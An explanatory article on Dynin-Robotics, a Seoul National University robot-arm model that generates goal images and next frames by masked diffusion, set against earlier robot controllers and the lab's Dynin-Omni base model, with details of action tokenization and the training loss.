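# Dynin-Robotics, a robot control model that pictures a task's outcome before acting

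## What Dynin-Robotics is and the ideas needed to follow it

Dynin-Robotics is a neural network that controls a robot arm. It takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs the movements the arm should make. The same network can also generate images, including one of how the scene should look when the task is done.

In one test run by the makers of Dynin-Robotics, four coloured cubes lie on a table in front of the arm, and the instruction is to stack them in a stated order, such as red at the bottom, then blue, green and yellow. Before the arm moves, the network can generate an image of the finished stack. It can then use that image, along with the camera image and the instruction, to produce the movements. The main question about the system is whether the generated image improves the movements.

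Dynin-Robotics comes from the AIDAS Lab at Seoul National University. Hoeun Lee led the project, Jaeik Kim and Jusang Oh were the other core contributors, and Jaeyoung Do, the professor who leads the team, is the corresponding author. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 78.4% over four tasks on a real robot arm. The team built the network on an earlier model from the same lab, which *Dynin-Omni* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presented in March as a single system for text, images and speech. Dynin-Robotics adds robot movements.

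The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September 2026, and press coverage followed in October. According to WATTBA's *Robot-AI uit Seoul stelt zich eerst voor hoe het eruit gaat zien*, a Dutch news article, the team will present the work in December at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Lee and colleagues do not mention a conference in the paper.

### Learning from recordings

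Today, a robot's software usually learns a task from examples of somebody doing it well, rather than from written rules. Associated Press' *A South Korean startup captures workers' techniques to develop AI brains* (2026) describes David Park, a food and beverages manager at the Lotte Hotel Seoul, who wore cameras on his head, chest and hands while folding a banquet napkin in April 2026. The startup, RLWRLD, is collecting motions like his in a database so that a robot can one day make the same fold.

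Dynin-Robotics learned from recordings of robots. For each moment, a recording contains the camera image, the movement the arm made next, and usually a line of text naming the task. The model can learn more directly from these recordings than from a film of Park's hands, which doesn't contain the commands that would make a metal gripper do the same thing.

Training uses small pieces of such recordings. In one, for example, the image shows the arm hovering to the right of a blue cube, the text is "put the blue cube on the red one", and the logged movement is left and down. The network predicts the movement from the image and text. The training software compares the prediction with the log and adjusts the network slightly, making the logged movement more probable when the image and text are similar. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network's output comes to resemble what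 a competent operator would have done.

Researchers call this behaviour cloning. In *LDA-1B*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues observe that recent large robot models rely heavily on it, and they object that it discards part of what the recordings contain. A recording shows both the arm's movements and their effect on the scene, such as a cube rising with the gripper or tipping over, but a network that only copies movements never has to predict those effects. This objection explains much of the interest in models that generate pictures. The later images are already in the recordings, so a network can practise predicting them without further data collection, although this takes more computing.

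### What goes in and what comes out

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network that turns images and an instruction into movements. Lee and colleagues give the example of the instruction "hand me something to cut the package", which doesn't name a tool. To carry it out, a robot's software has to connect cutting with a knife or a pair of scissors (language), locate one in the camera image (vision), and close the gripper around it in the right place (action). A model could manage the first two steps and still fail at the third.

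In the reported experiments, the robot's movements are based only on colour camera images and text. The design allows for other sensors, such as force or touch sensors, but the team did not use them. The network can therefore detect a cube starting to slip from the gripper only through the images.

The model outputs each movement as seven numbers. Three give a change in position or a target position, measured forward or back, left or right, and up or down. Three more give the rotation of the robot's hand, which can tip forward like a jug being poured, lean sideways, or turn on the spot. The seventh controls the gripper.

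As an illustration with invented values, take the moment just before the arm picks up a cube. The movement might be

(0, 0, −1 cm, 0, 0, 0, open),

which means: go straight down by one centimetre, do not rotate, keep the gripper open. A few movements later the first six numbers might all be zero while the seventh changes to "closed". The gripper's number differs from the others in one respect. It always states how open the gripper should be, and never a change to be added to its present state.

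These numbers describe the hand, not the joints of the arm. The two are easy to confuse because the arm in the team's tests, a Franka Research 3, also has seven joints. The network specifies where the hand should go, and the arm's control software works out how the joints must turn to get it there. This is useful for a model that learns from many kinds of robot, since two arms with different joints can both move a hand one centimetre down.

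### Tokens and action chunks

Language models work with tokens, which are codes from a fixed list. A text token typically stands for a word or part of a word. Dynin-Robotics represents everything it handles as tokens, so its list has codes for pieces of text, pieces of an image, and values in a movement.

Text is easy to split into tokens, but movements are harder because a distance can take any value and the list of tokens is fixed. Dynin-Robotics therefore rounds each of the seven numbers to the nearest value on a fixed list, which introduces a small error, and turns it into one token. Instructions, photographs and movements are then all rows of tokens, so one network can take in or produce any of them. Dynin-Robotics produces its tokens by masked diffusion, which means that it starts with all of them hidden and fills them in over several passes.

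The network predicts a short run of consecutive movements together, called an action chunk, rather than one movement at a time. A chunk here is usually five movements long, with seven tokens per movement, so it takes 5 × 7 = 35 tokens. The tokens follow the order of the movements, with all seven for the first movement coming before those for the second.

Lee and colleagues report that their real-arm set-up runs at 15 movements a second, so a chunk of five movements lasts a third of a second. A twenty-second stacking attempt needs 300 movements, or 60 consecutive chunks.

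### Why the arm replans

The first camera image goes out of date as soon as the arm touches something, so predicting all 300 movements from it and then playing them back would be simpler but unreliable. If the gripper nudges the green cube two centimetres to the side while placing the blue one, the plan still sends the gripper to where the green cube used to be. The gripper misses the cube, and the remaining movements are wasted.

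Small errors add up even without such accidents. If every movement lands half a millimetre off in the same direction, the hand is 15 centimetres out of place after 300 movements. To correct this drift, the robot has to look again every few movements.

The robot looks again by replanning. The network predicts a chunk of actions, the arm carries out some or all of it, the camera takes a new image, and the network predicts a new chunk from that image. Engineers call this receding-horizon control because the end of the plan keeps moving ahead as the robot advances. Replanning does not guarantee recovery. If the tower has collapsed, the new image will show that, but the network may have had few recordings from which to learn how to respond.

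An arm that carries out all five predicted movements before replanning needs fewer runs of the network, but it cannot respond to anything new for a third of a second. If it replans after every movement, it can react sooner, though the network has to run five times as often and four fifths of what it predicts is discarded. Lee and colleagues state that their system replans, but they do not say after how many movements it did so on the real arm, so the robot's reaction time in those tests is unknown.

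### Counting successes

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, by a real arm or in a simulator, from the first camera image until the robot finishes or the attempt fails. The success rate is the share of rollouts that end with the task's final condition met.

The four tasks on the real arm each had one such condition. One required the named fruit to be at the target location, and another required the coloured cubes to be in boxes of the same colour. The other two required a stable stack of four cubes, one in any order and one in the order given by the instruction.

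This way of counting is strict: a robot that places three cubes perfectly and knocks the stack over with the fourth scores the same as a robot that never moves. A robot with a low success rate may therefore still do much of the task correctly, and two robots with equal rates may fail in very different ways. In a simulated comparison of two rival models, the team also reports a progress score, which credits partial completion. For the real arm, they report only success rates.

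Their overall figure for the arm is the plain average of its success rates on the four tasks, which can hide large differences between tasks. A robot that always succeeds at two tasks and half the time at the other two averages 75%, and so does one that succeeds 75% of the time at every task. For someone who wants a robot for stacking, the stacking rates are more useful than the average.

### Two kinds of predicted picture

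The network can generate two different pictures of the future, and much depends on keeping them apart.

The first is the next frame. The network receives the current image, the instruction and an action chunk, and predicts the camera image that comes immediately afterwards. In the cube example, if the chunk lowers the gripper towards the red cube, the predicted image would show the gripper slightly lower and the four cubes where they were.

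The second is the goal image. For this the network receives only the image from the start of the attempt and the instruction, with no movements at all, and it predicts the scene at the end of the task. Here the picture would show the finished stack. In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given", the network learns

P(next frame | current image, instruction, action chunk)

and

P(goal image | first image, instruction).

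Only next-frame prediction takes the action chunk as input, and most of the practical differences between the two follow from that. It can help compare movements, because the network can predict a picture for each of two candidate chunks. A goal image alone cannot do this, because it is produced without an action chunk. It shows how the task should end, but not how the arm should get there.

Next frames and goal images are also hard to predict for different reasons. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a predicted next frame can look excellent even if it misses the one small change that mattered, such as whether the gripper actually caught the cube. In a goal image, nearly everything of interest has changed, and there may be many correct answers. If the instruction doesn't specify where on the table the stack should stand, a picture with the stack on the left is as good as one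 with it on the right, although only one matches the recording.

A next frame shows the scene a fraction of a second ahead, while a goal image shows the end of the task without the steps between. Press accounts tend to merge the two. WATTBA, for instance, writes that the model first makes an image of the table after the next movement or at the end of the task, and then discusses "the predicted image" as if it were one thing with two uses. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot always pictures the whole task step by step before it acts.

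The network can also skip the picture and go directly from the current image and the instruction to a chunk of movements. Lee and colleagues describe generating a goal image first as their default, and they did so for a standard set of simulated tasks, but they do not say which method they used on the real arm. The arm's results therefore don't show whether generating an image of the finished stack helps the robot build it. A better test would be to run one trained network on the same tasks with and without goal images.

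## Robot control by language models and by video prediction, 2017 to early 2026

The idea of predicting an image before moving a robot arm is about ten years old. *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016), presented at a robotics conference in 2017, described an arm that pushed objects around a bin by predicting what each possible push would do. Since then, many researchers have built robot controllers on existing vision-language models, which are good at understanding instructions, or on existing video generators, which are good at predicting motion. Dynin-Robotics belongs to a later group of models designed to do both in one network.

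### Visual foresight

A person set a task for Finn and Levine's robot arm by clicking on a point in the camera image, such as one on a bottle, and then on the place where that point should end up. The software had to find a push that would move the point there, with no written instruction and without having been shown how to push.

Its knowledge came from 50,000 pushes that ten arms had made at random, in bins holding 10 to 20 objects each. From these recordings a network learned to predict the next camera images, given the current images and a series of commands. It did this by estimating where each pixel was likely to move, which also gave the software a way to score a push. Suppose P_t gives the probability that the clicked point is at each position in the image after t steps, and F_t is the predicted movement of the pixels. Then

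P_{t+1} = F_t ⊙ P_t,

where ⊙ means applying that movement to the probabilities. Repeating the calculation for each command gives the probability that the point reaches its target.

At the start of a task, the software scored 40 random command sequences, kept the best ten, and drew 40 new ones that resembled them. After four rounds, it sent the first command of the best sequence to the arm. It then replanned about every 200 milliseconds, using a single round of 20 sequences.

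In the tests, the clicked point started an average of 5.1 pixels from its target and ended 2.5 pixels away, in images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The best of the simpler methods moved the hand in the direction the point had to travel, correcting its course along the way, and left the point 3.2 pixels from the target. Prediction helped, but the point still covered only about half the distance. Some failures came from wrong predictions, as when an empty bottle slid along with the arm when it should have turned. Others occurred when the arm blocked the camera's view of an object, and the software treated the clicked point as part of the arm and moved the arm to the target instead of the object.

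With this approach, the same predictive network can serve many tasks. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) lists later uses, such as putting an apple on a plate and turning a stapler around, with no retraining for each new task. But clicking is a poor substitute for giving an instruction, because a person who wants to say "hand me something to cut the package" would have to find the knife first and click on it.

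### Starting from a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text, mostly from the web, for tasks such as describing a picture or answering questions about it. It is a useful starting point for a robot controller because it already connects words with objects. *VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the instruction "move the Coke can to Taylor Swift", from RT-2, a 2023 robot model. Robot recordings are unlikely to include pictures of Taylor Swift, but a model first trained on web images can recognise her and only has to learn the movement.

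RT-2 produced movements as tokens, much as a language model produces words. Generating tokens one at a time is slow for a robot that needs dozens of commands a second. π0.5 and GR00T N1 instead attach a separate action network to a vision-language model.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, presented a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls two-armed robots on wheels and does household chores. If the instruction is to put away the dishes, the model first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements for that step. In the notation of probability,

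P(movements, step | observation, instruction) = P(movements | observation, step) × P(step | observation, instruction),

where the observation consists of the camera images and the robot's own position. The instruction appears only in the last factor. Once the model has written the smaller step, the movements depend on that step and the observation.

The action network in π0.5 has its own weights but can use what the larger model has computed from the images and text. For the first 280,000 training steps, the model predicted movements as tokens because this made training faster. Only the last 80,000 steps included the action network.

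*GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar design from NVIDIA, intended mainly for humanoid robots. Its vision-language model accounts for 1.34 billion of the system's 2.2 billion parameters. The action network uses the output of a middle layer of that model rather than the final layer, because NVIDIA found that this was faster and led to more successes. The system takes about 64 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 16 movements on an NVIDIA L40 processor. Lee and colleagues compared Dynin-Robotics with a later version, GR00T N1.6.

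### How flow matching produces a movement

The action networks in π0.5 and GR00T N1 both use flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in a few steps. During training, the software takes a recorded chunk of movements, A, and an equal quantity of random numbers, ε. It mixes them in some proportion τ between 0 and 1:

noisy chunk = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

The network receives the noisy chunk together with information about the images and text, and learns to estimate A − ε. This difference is the direction that leads from the random numbers to the recorded movement. (Both papers print it with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit the update rule in *GR00T N1*.)

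To produce a new movement, the network starts from purely random numbers, estimates the direction, takes a step that way, and repeats. Suppose, using invented values, that the right movement is −1.0 and the random starting number is 0.6. The difference is −1.6, so four equal steps of −0.4 lead from 0.6 to 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0. In practice the right movement isn't known in advance, so the network has to estimate the direction again at each step, for all the numbers in the chunk together. GR00T N1 takes four steps and π0.5 takes ten.

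The random start is useful when there are several good movements. If two candies lie on a table, a robot can reach for either one, but a network that learns to give a single best answer may average the two movements and reach into the empty space between them. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes this failure in a rival model, OpenVLA-OFT+, and suggests that it may come from training that penalises the distance between predicted and recorded movements. With flow matching, different random starts can lead the robot to different candies.

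Flow matching adjusts the numbers themselves, so it avoids the rounding that Dynin-Robotics needs to turn movements into tokens.

### How well π0.5 transfers to new homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data, on tasks like putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. They report that the model succeeded consistently across the homes. In a separate experiment in mock homes, they varied the number of locations in the training data from 3 to 104. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes.

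Black and colleagues also trained a version without web data. It was not measurably worse on the household tasks, but when asked to pick up particular objects by name, it did significantly worse on kinds of object that were missing from the robot recordings. This is good evidence for the main argument in favour of vision-language models, since web data helped with objects that the recordings lacked.

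### Starting from a video generator

*mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting a robot controller from a video generator, since internet video already shows how objects behave. Photographs and captions contain little about how things move, so a controller that starts from them has to learn how objects slide, bend and fall from robot recordings. These are expensive because a person usually has to steer the robot through each one.

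NVIDIA used video generators only to make training data for GR00T N1, adding 827 hours of generated video to 88 hours of recordings. The model doesn't generate video when it controls a robot.

The company mimic robotics developed Mimic-Video with researchers at ETH Zurich, Microsoft and UC Berkeley. It builds on Cosmos-Predict2, a two-billion-parameter NVIDIA video generator that takes a few camera frames and an instruction and predicts the frames that follow. The team first adjusted the generator with videos of robots, then froze it and trained a separate action network to work out movements from the generator's internal activity. Engineers call this inverse dynamics, which means finding the movements that would produce a given change in a scene.

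The action network in Mimic-Video receives the robot's position and the generator's internal activity, but not the instruction. The instruction can therefore affect the robot's movements only through the generator.

The generator also uses flow matching, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a clear video remains. Pai and colleagues tested stopping the generator before the video was finished. In their simulated tests, average success was highest when they ran the generator only once, on pure noise, which is too early to produce a usable picture. The robot therefore benefits from a network that has learned to predict video, although in normal use its action network never receives a finished prediction.

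The researchers suspect that errors in the finished videos impair the action network. In another test, they gave it information from the real future frames, which a working robot could never have, and it succeeded almost every time. Accurate predictions would evidently be very useful, but the generated videos weren't accurate enough. This matters for Dynin-Robotics, which does finish its goal images. Fast-WAM took up the same question in 2026.

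To compare video generators with vision-language models as starting points, Pai and colleagues also built a model in the style of π0.5. It used the same action network and robot data as Mimic-Video but started from a vision-language model. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, Mimic-Video matched that model's best success rate with a tenth of the data. On SIMPLER-Bridge, another simulated test, Mimic-Video succeeded in 46.9% of attempts, compared with 35.4% for the π0.5-style model. These results compare the two starting points fairly, but they don't show how Mimic-Video compares with the real π0.5, which had learned from far more robot data.

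The Mimic-Video paper reports an average score of 93.9% on three groups of LIBERO tasks. Lee and colleagues list higher scores for the model, averaging 96.9%.

### Choosing between predicted outcomes

Cosmos Policy, from NVIDIA and Stanford University, starts from the same video generator but adds no action network. The generator works on a sequence of compressed video frames, and Cosmos Policy inserts extra frames that hold numbers instead of pictures. To insert a chunk of movements, it scales their values to between −1 and 1 and repeats them until they fill a frame.

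For a robot with three cameras, the row of frames begins with the robot's current position and camera images. The movements come next, followed by the position and three images predicted for the moment after those movements. The last frame holds the value, a single number that estimates how well the attempt will end. One network fills in the movements, the predicted images and the value by the same process that previously generated video.

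In Cosmos Policy's simpler mode, the robot carries out the predicted movements and the software discards the predicted outcomes. This mode averaged 98.5% success on LIBERO. Removing the outcome predictions from training lowered average success by 1.5 points, so learning to predict outcomes helped a little even though the robot didn't use those predictions while acting. Starting from random weights instead of the video generator's weights lowered success by 3.9 points.

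The other mode is close to Finn and Levine's method. The network generates several chunks, predicts the images that each would lead to, and estimates their value, and the robot carries out the chunk with the highest value. To make the estimates more reliable, the team has the network predict each outcome three times and estimate the value of each prediction five times, for 15 estimates per chunk. The team tested this on two difficult tasks with a real two-armed robot, collecting candies in a bowl and putting candy in a zip-lock bag. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose by 12.5 points.

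This gain required more data. The network had at first learned only from successful demonstrations, so it could fail to predict mistakes such as losing hold of the bag's slider. The team trained a second copy on 648 recorded attempts and used it to judge the first copy's proposals. Finn and Levine had avoided this problem because they trained their arms on random pushes, both good and bad.

It was also slow, since *Cosmos Policy* reports that choosing one chunk takes about five seconds, and a chunk lasts two seconds on this robot. That delay may be acceptable when the robot is handling a bag lying on a table, but not when the object moves by itself.

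### A test with random instructions

A robot controller built on a video generator may make little use of written instructions, even though the generator accepts them. Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing Mimic-Video with π0.5 on two tasks from VLABench, a simulated benchmark from Fudan University.

VLABench has 100 categories of tasks and more than 2,000 objects. Zhang and colleagues designed it for instructions that require general knowledge or only hint at what the person wants. In one task the robot must know that the tulip is the national flower of the Netherlands, and in another it must infer from a conversation that someone wants a cold cola.

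The two tasks in the Seoul team's test were SelectFruit, where the arm has to pick out the right fruit, and InsertFlower, where it has to grasp a flower, line it up and insert it. VLABench groups its tests into numbered tracks, and the team used three of them:

- Track 1 has direct instructions. An invented example for SelectFruit would be "pick the banana".
- Track 3 describes the target through common knowledge, as in "pick the fruit that monkeys are famous for eating".
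- Track 4 expresses the request indirectly, as in "I'd like something I can peel".

The models trained only on Track 1 wording, so Tracks 3 and 4 test whether they can follow instructions worded differently. π0.5 did better than Mimic-Video on SelectFruit in all three tracks. The two were closer on InsertFlower, where Mimic-Video did particularly well with the indirect wording of Track 4.

That result could mean that Mimic-Video understands indirect wording well, or that it pays little regard to wording of any kind. To find out more, the team replaced the instruction with a random string of the same length and left everything else unchanged. They recorded the success rate and also the progress score, which VLABench defines as

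progress = 0.2 × (share of targets chosen correctly) + 0.8 × (share of steps completed).

The weights are the benchmark's default values. The results were as follows.

| Model | Task | Success, real instruction | Success, random string | Progress, real instruction | Progress, random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | SelectFruit | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| π0.5 | InsertFlower | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
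| Mimic-Video | SelectFruit | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mimic-Video | InsertFlower | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Without the instruction, π0.5 lost about half its successes on each task. Mimic-Video lost none, which suggests that it was making little use of the words. This may be because the instruction reaches its action network only through the video generator, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

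The success rates alone are weak evidence because Mimic-Video rarely succeeded. On SelectFruit it started at 8%, so it could lose at most 8 points. Its progress score is more informative because it started at 0.53, which left plenty of room to fall, and it didn't change. π0.5's progress score fell to the same 0.53 when the model was given a random string.

Lee and colleagues don't state how many attempts they made, but all eight success rates are consistent with 50 attempts each. If so, Mimic-Video's apparent improvement on InsertFlower was from 9 successes to 14, which could easily be chance. π0.5 would have dropped from 32 successes to 17 on SelectFruit, which is unlikely to be chance, and from 16 to 8 on InsertFlower, where chance is harder to rule out.

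This experiment also can't be generalised to all models built on video generators, because it covers only two tasks and one such model, which the Seoul team had trained on these tasks itself. That model had barely learned to pick up fruit, so its results give little indication of whether a better-trained version would pick the right one. The team's real-arm tests do point the same way, since Mimic-Video and Cosmos Policy both did worst when the instruction set the order of colours in a stack. But the team reports no random-instruction result for Dynin-Robotics, so there is no direct comparison of how much the three models depend on the words.

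### Instructions, images and movements in one network

Lee and colleagues cite the contrast between π0.5 and Mimic-Video as a reason to study instructions and visual prediction together in one network. Other groups had already built networks that combine visual prediction with control.

Jun Cen, Chaohui Yu and colleagues released WorldVLA in June 2025. It is a single network that learns both to produce movements and to predict images of their results. Like most language models, it is autoregressive, meaning that it produces tokens in a fixed order and each token can depend only on earlier ones. According to the Seoul team's comparison, WorldVLA does not use a predicted goal image to guide its movements.

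UD-VLA, which Jiayi Chen, Wenxuan Song and colleagues released in November 2025, uses masked diffusion instead. So does MMaDA-VLA, which Yang Liu, Pengxiang Ding and colleagues released in March 2026. Both models fill in the tokens of a future image and the tokens of the movements together, over several passes. In the cube example, an early pass might fill in the part of the image that shows where the stack will stand, and the next pass can use that part to fill in the movements. Movement tokens that are already filled in can also influence the parts of the image that are still hidden.

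UD-VLA and MMaDA-VLA used predicted images to guide robot movements before Dynin-Robotics appeared. Dynin-Robotics uses the same basic method, which is masked diffusion over one set of tokens for text, images and movements.

Dynin-Robotics adds separate next-frame prediction, which the Seoul team does not list for UD-VLA or MMaDA-VLA in its comparison. It also learns to write a description of a task from images of a robot doing it.

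Lee and colleagues support their claim to novelty with a table comparing about thirty robot models on six abilities, including goal-image prediction, next-frame prediction and the comparison of candidate movements. Only Dynin-Robotics has all six. However, the team chose which abilities to list, and each also appears in at least one other model. Cosmos Policy, for example, already compared candidate movements by their predicted outcomes. Dynin-Robotics is new in combining the six abilities and in using one set of weights for all of them. Cosmos Policy used a second trained copy of its model to judge the candidates.

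## The base model of spring 2026 and how robot movements became tokens

Most of Dynin-Robotics comes from Dynin-Omni, the lab's earlier model for text, images and speech. Dynin-Omni generates all its output by masked diffusion, a method researchers developed for language. To control a robot this way, the Seoul team had to turn movements into tokens.

### Filling in hidden tokens

Most language models write from left to right. For a sequence of L tokens, such a model learns

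P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

A masked diffusion model instead starts with a placeholder in every position and can fill the positions in any order.

Suppose a network receives images of a robot at work and must write the instruction "put the blue cube on the red one" in four passes. For simplicity, assume each of the eight words is one token.

1. The software sets out eight placeholders.
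2. The network predicts all eight words at once, giving a probability for every possible word in every position.
3. The software keeps the two predictions with the highest probability, perhaps "put" and "cube", and hides the other six again.
4. The network predicts those six again, this time with "put" and "cube" visible, and the software keeps two more.

After two further passes, no placeholders remain. In general, if a share t of the tokens is hidden before a pass and a share s should be hidden after it, the software hides s/t of the new predictions again. In the second pass here, t is 3/4 and s is 1/2, so the software hides two thirds of the six new predictions again.

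In theory, the software should choose at random which predictions to hide again. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, hid the least confident ones instead, and Dynin-Omni does the same. Once kept, a word normally stays fixed.

Predicting several tokens at once saves passes, but the tokens may not make sense together. If the images leave it unclear which cube goes on top, the network may give "blue" and "red" a probability of one half each in both colour positions. Only blue on red and red on blue make sense, but if the software draws both colours in the same pass, it draws them independently and gets the same colour twice half the time. *DiLaDiff* (2026) identifies this false assumption of independence as the reason masked diffusion models fall short of their promised speed. Keeping only confident predictions helps, because the software can settle one uncertain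 colour first and let the network adjust the other.

Predicting tokens in any order suits robot movements. In a chunk of five movements, the easiest thing to predict may be that the gripper closes in the fourth. A masked diffusion model can predict that first and then fill in a descent that fits it, whereas a left-to-right model has to predict the first three movements before the fourth. Free order also helps with images, because the top left corner is no better a starting point than any other.

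### Masked diffusion in language models

*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) showed that masked diffusion worked better for text than researchers had thought. Its model, MDLM, learned by guessing hidden words, as the older language model BERT had, but the share of words hidden each time was random. This let MDLM generate text starting from only placeholders. It still trailed left-to-right models by 15–25% on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

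Nie and colleagues then trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 65.9%, against 65.4% for LLaMA3 8B, a left-to-right model trained on 15 trillion tokens. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, it scored 49.8%, against 57.6% for LLaMA3. LLaDA also did better than GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse, a kind of task that left-to-right models often do poorly. The ability to predict in either direction is useful in a robot model, which may have to predict a picture from a movement or the reverse.

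*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that left-to-right models still dominate and that LLaDA trailed Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. It also cites studies in which masked diffusion models made better use of limited text when trained on it repeatedly. Robot recordings are also scarce, so the same advantage might carry over, but results on text can't establish that.

Some later models learn masked diffusion from scratch, as LLaDA did, and others convert a finished left-to-right model. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled masked diffusion up to 100 billion parameters. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists their model among the converted models. Dynin-Omni descends from the original LLaDA through MMaDA, a 2025 model that added images.

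### What Dynin-Omni can do

Dynin-Omni has about 8 billion parameters. It can read and write text, understand and produce speech, interpret video, and interpret, generate and edit images. Its vocabulary has 126,080 text tokens, 8,192 image tokens and 4,096 speech tokens.

A separate network, the image tokenizer, divides an image into a coarse grid, describes each cell with a set of numbers, and replaces each description with the nearest of its 8,192 codes. If each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, for example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 256 tokens. A matching decoder turns the codes back into a picture. For video, the tokenizer processes a few sampled frames one by one.

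Kim and colleagues warn that the tokenizer limits how much fine detail a generated image can preserve. This matters more for a robot than for an illustration, because only a few pixels may show whether a gripper has caught the edge of a cube. If the tokenizer loses that detail, the main network can't receive or generate it.

The team trained Dynin-Omni from MMaDA in three stages, which took 63,425 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 processors. The first stage taught the model video and speech, but it lost much of what MMaDA could do. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 56.3% to 4.2%. Before the second stage, the team averaged the weights of the two networks, with 60% from MMaDA and 40% from the new version. For the weights tied to individual tokens, they used MMaDA's values for the old tokens and the new version's values for the new speech tokens. The second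 stage trained the model on all types of data together, and the third added harder problems and larger images.

After 10,000 updates in the second stage, the network repaired by averaging scored 38% on GSM8K, compared with 18% for one that had skipped the averaging. By the end of the third stage, its score had risen to 83.7%. The size of the gain over MMaDA is less certain, because Kim and colleagues give MMaDA's score as 56.3% in one table and 73.4% in another.

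The finished model came close to specialised models on several tests, though not in mathematics:

| Test | Dynin-Omni | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 75.9% | 76.9% (Qwen3-8B) |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 83.7% | 89.8% (Qwen3-8B) |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 47.4% | 60.8% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Video-MME, questions about videos | 63.4% | 66.0% (InternVL3-8B) |
| GenEval, images that match a description | 0.87 | 0.87 (Qwen-Image) |
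| LibriSpeech, wrong words in clear speech (lower is better) | 2.1% | 1.6% (Qwen3-ASR) |

Two of Dynin-Omni's abilities are especially relevant to a robot. One is image editing, where the model takes a picture and an instruction and produces a changed picture. Predicting a goal image has the same form, so the model had already trained on a similar task, with more than a million pairs of images, before it was trained on any robot data.

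The other is producing text, an image and speech together, so that each can influence the others while all are still incomplete. Kim and colleagues tested this on 64 examples by stopping one kind of output from exchanging information with the other two. Without any blocking, 31% of the words in the generated speech differed from the intended line. This rose to 42% when they cut off the image and 67% when they cut off the text. Unfinished outputs can evidently improve one another in this kind of network, but whether an unfinished picture also improves a movement needs to be tested on a robot.

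### What changed for the robot

The Seoul team trained Dynin-Omni's main network further on robot recordings. They froze the text and image tokenizers and the decoders that turn tokens back into words and pictures. Robot training could therefore teach the main network to choose better image tokens, but it couldn't improve how well those tokens represent grippers and cubes.

Lee and colleagues also added a block of codes for movements and reserved more blocks for force, touch and other sensors, which their experiments didn't use. The speech codes from Dynin-Omni remained in the network, but the robot training didn't use them either.

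When the network fills in a placeholder, the software allows only the right kind of code, so a position in a movement can receive a movement code but not a word or a piece of an image. All seven numbers in a movement share the same codes, so code 20 describes a distance in the first position and how open the gripper should be in the seventh.

Adding movements could make the network lose older abilities, a risk Kim and colleagues also faced when they added speech. Lee and colleagues describe no averaging step after robot training and don't repeat Dynin-Omni's language tests on the new model, so it is unclear how much general knowledge the model kept. A robot needs such knowledge to follow the common-knowledge instructions in VLABench.

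### The training loss

During training, the software hides some of the tokens that the network should produce. To teach movements, for instance, it shows the network the camera image and the instruction but hides part of the recorded chunk. Hiding different parts of a recording lets the same procedure teach the network to predict movements, pictures and text.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For one example it is

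loss = 1 / (ρ × L) × Σ −log P(correct token | everything visible),

where the sum covers only the hidden tokens. L is the number of tokens in the part to be predicted, and ρ is the probability of hiding that the software drew for this example. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

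If the software hides tokens with a probability of 0.4 and 14 of a chunk's 35 tokens end up hidden, it divides their summed error by 0.4 × 35 = 14, which gives the average error per hidden token. At a probability of 0.8, it would hide about 28 tokens and divide by 28. Without this division, an example with 28 hidden tokens would count about twice as much as one with 14 because it has more errors to add up. Dividing by the token count L also stops an image with hundreds of tokens from outweighing a chunk with 35.

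The factor 1/ρ also has a theoretical basis. Nie and colleagues use the same factor and cite a proof that the resulting average loss is never lower than −log P of the complete sequence. Lowering the loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the probability the network assigns to the training data. The proof assumes that the software hides each token independently. Dynin-Robotics does this for text and images but hides movement tokens in unbroken blocks, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to movements.

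Lee and colleagues don't explain why they hide movements in blocks, but doing so probably makes the task harder to solve by copying. Neighbouring movements are often nearly the same, so if the software hid single tokens, the network could predict many of them from the movements on either side without using the image.

### From millimetres to tokens

To turn a movement into tokens, the software divides the usual range of each number into equal intervals, called bins, and gives each bin a code. It first rescales the number a to a value n between −1 and 1:

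n = 2 × (a − low) / (high − low) − 1.

With B bins, numbered from 0, the bin is then

bin = B × (n + 1) / 2, rounded down.

To move the arm, the software reverses the calculation, using the middle of the bin:

n′ = 2 × (bin + ½) / B − 1,

a′ = low + (n′ + 1) / 2 × (high − low).

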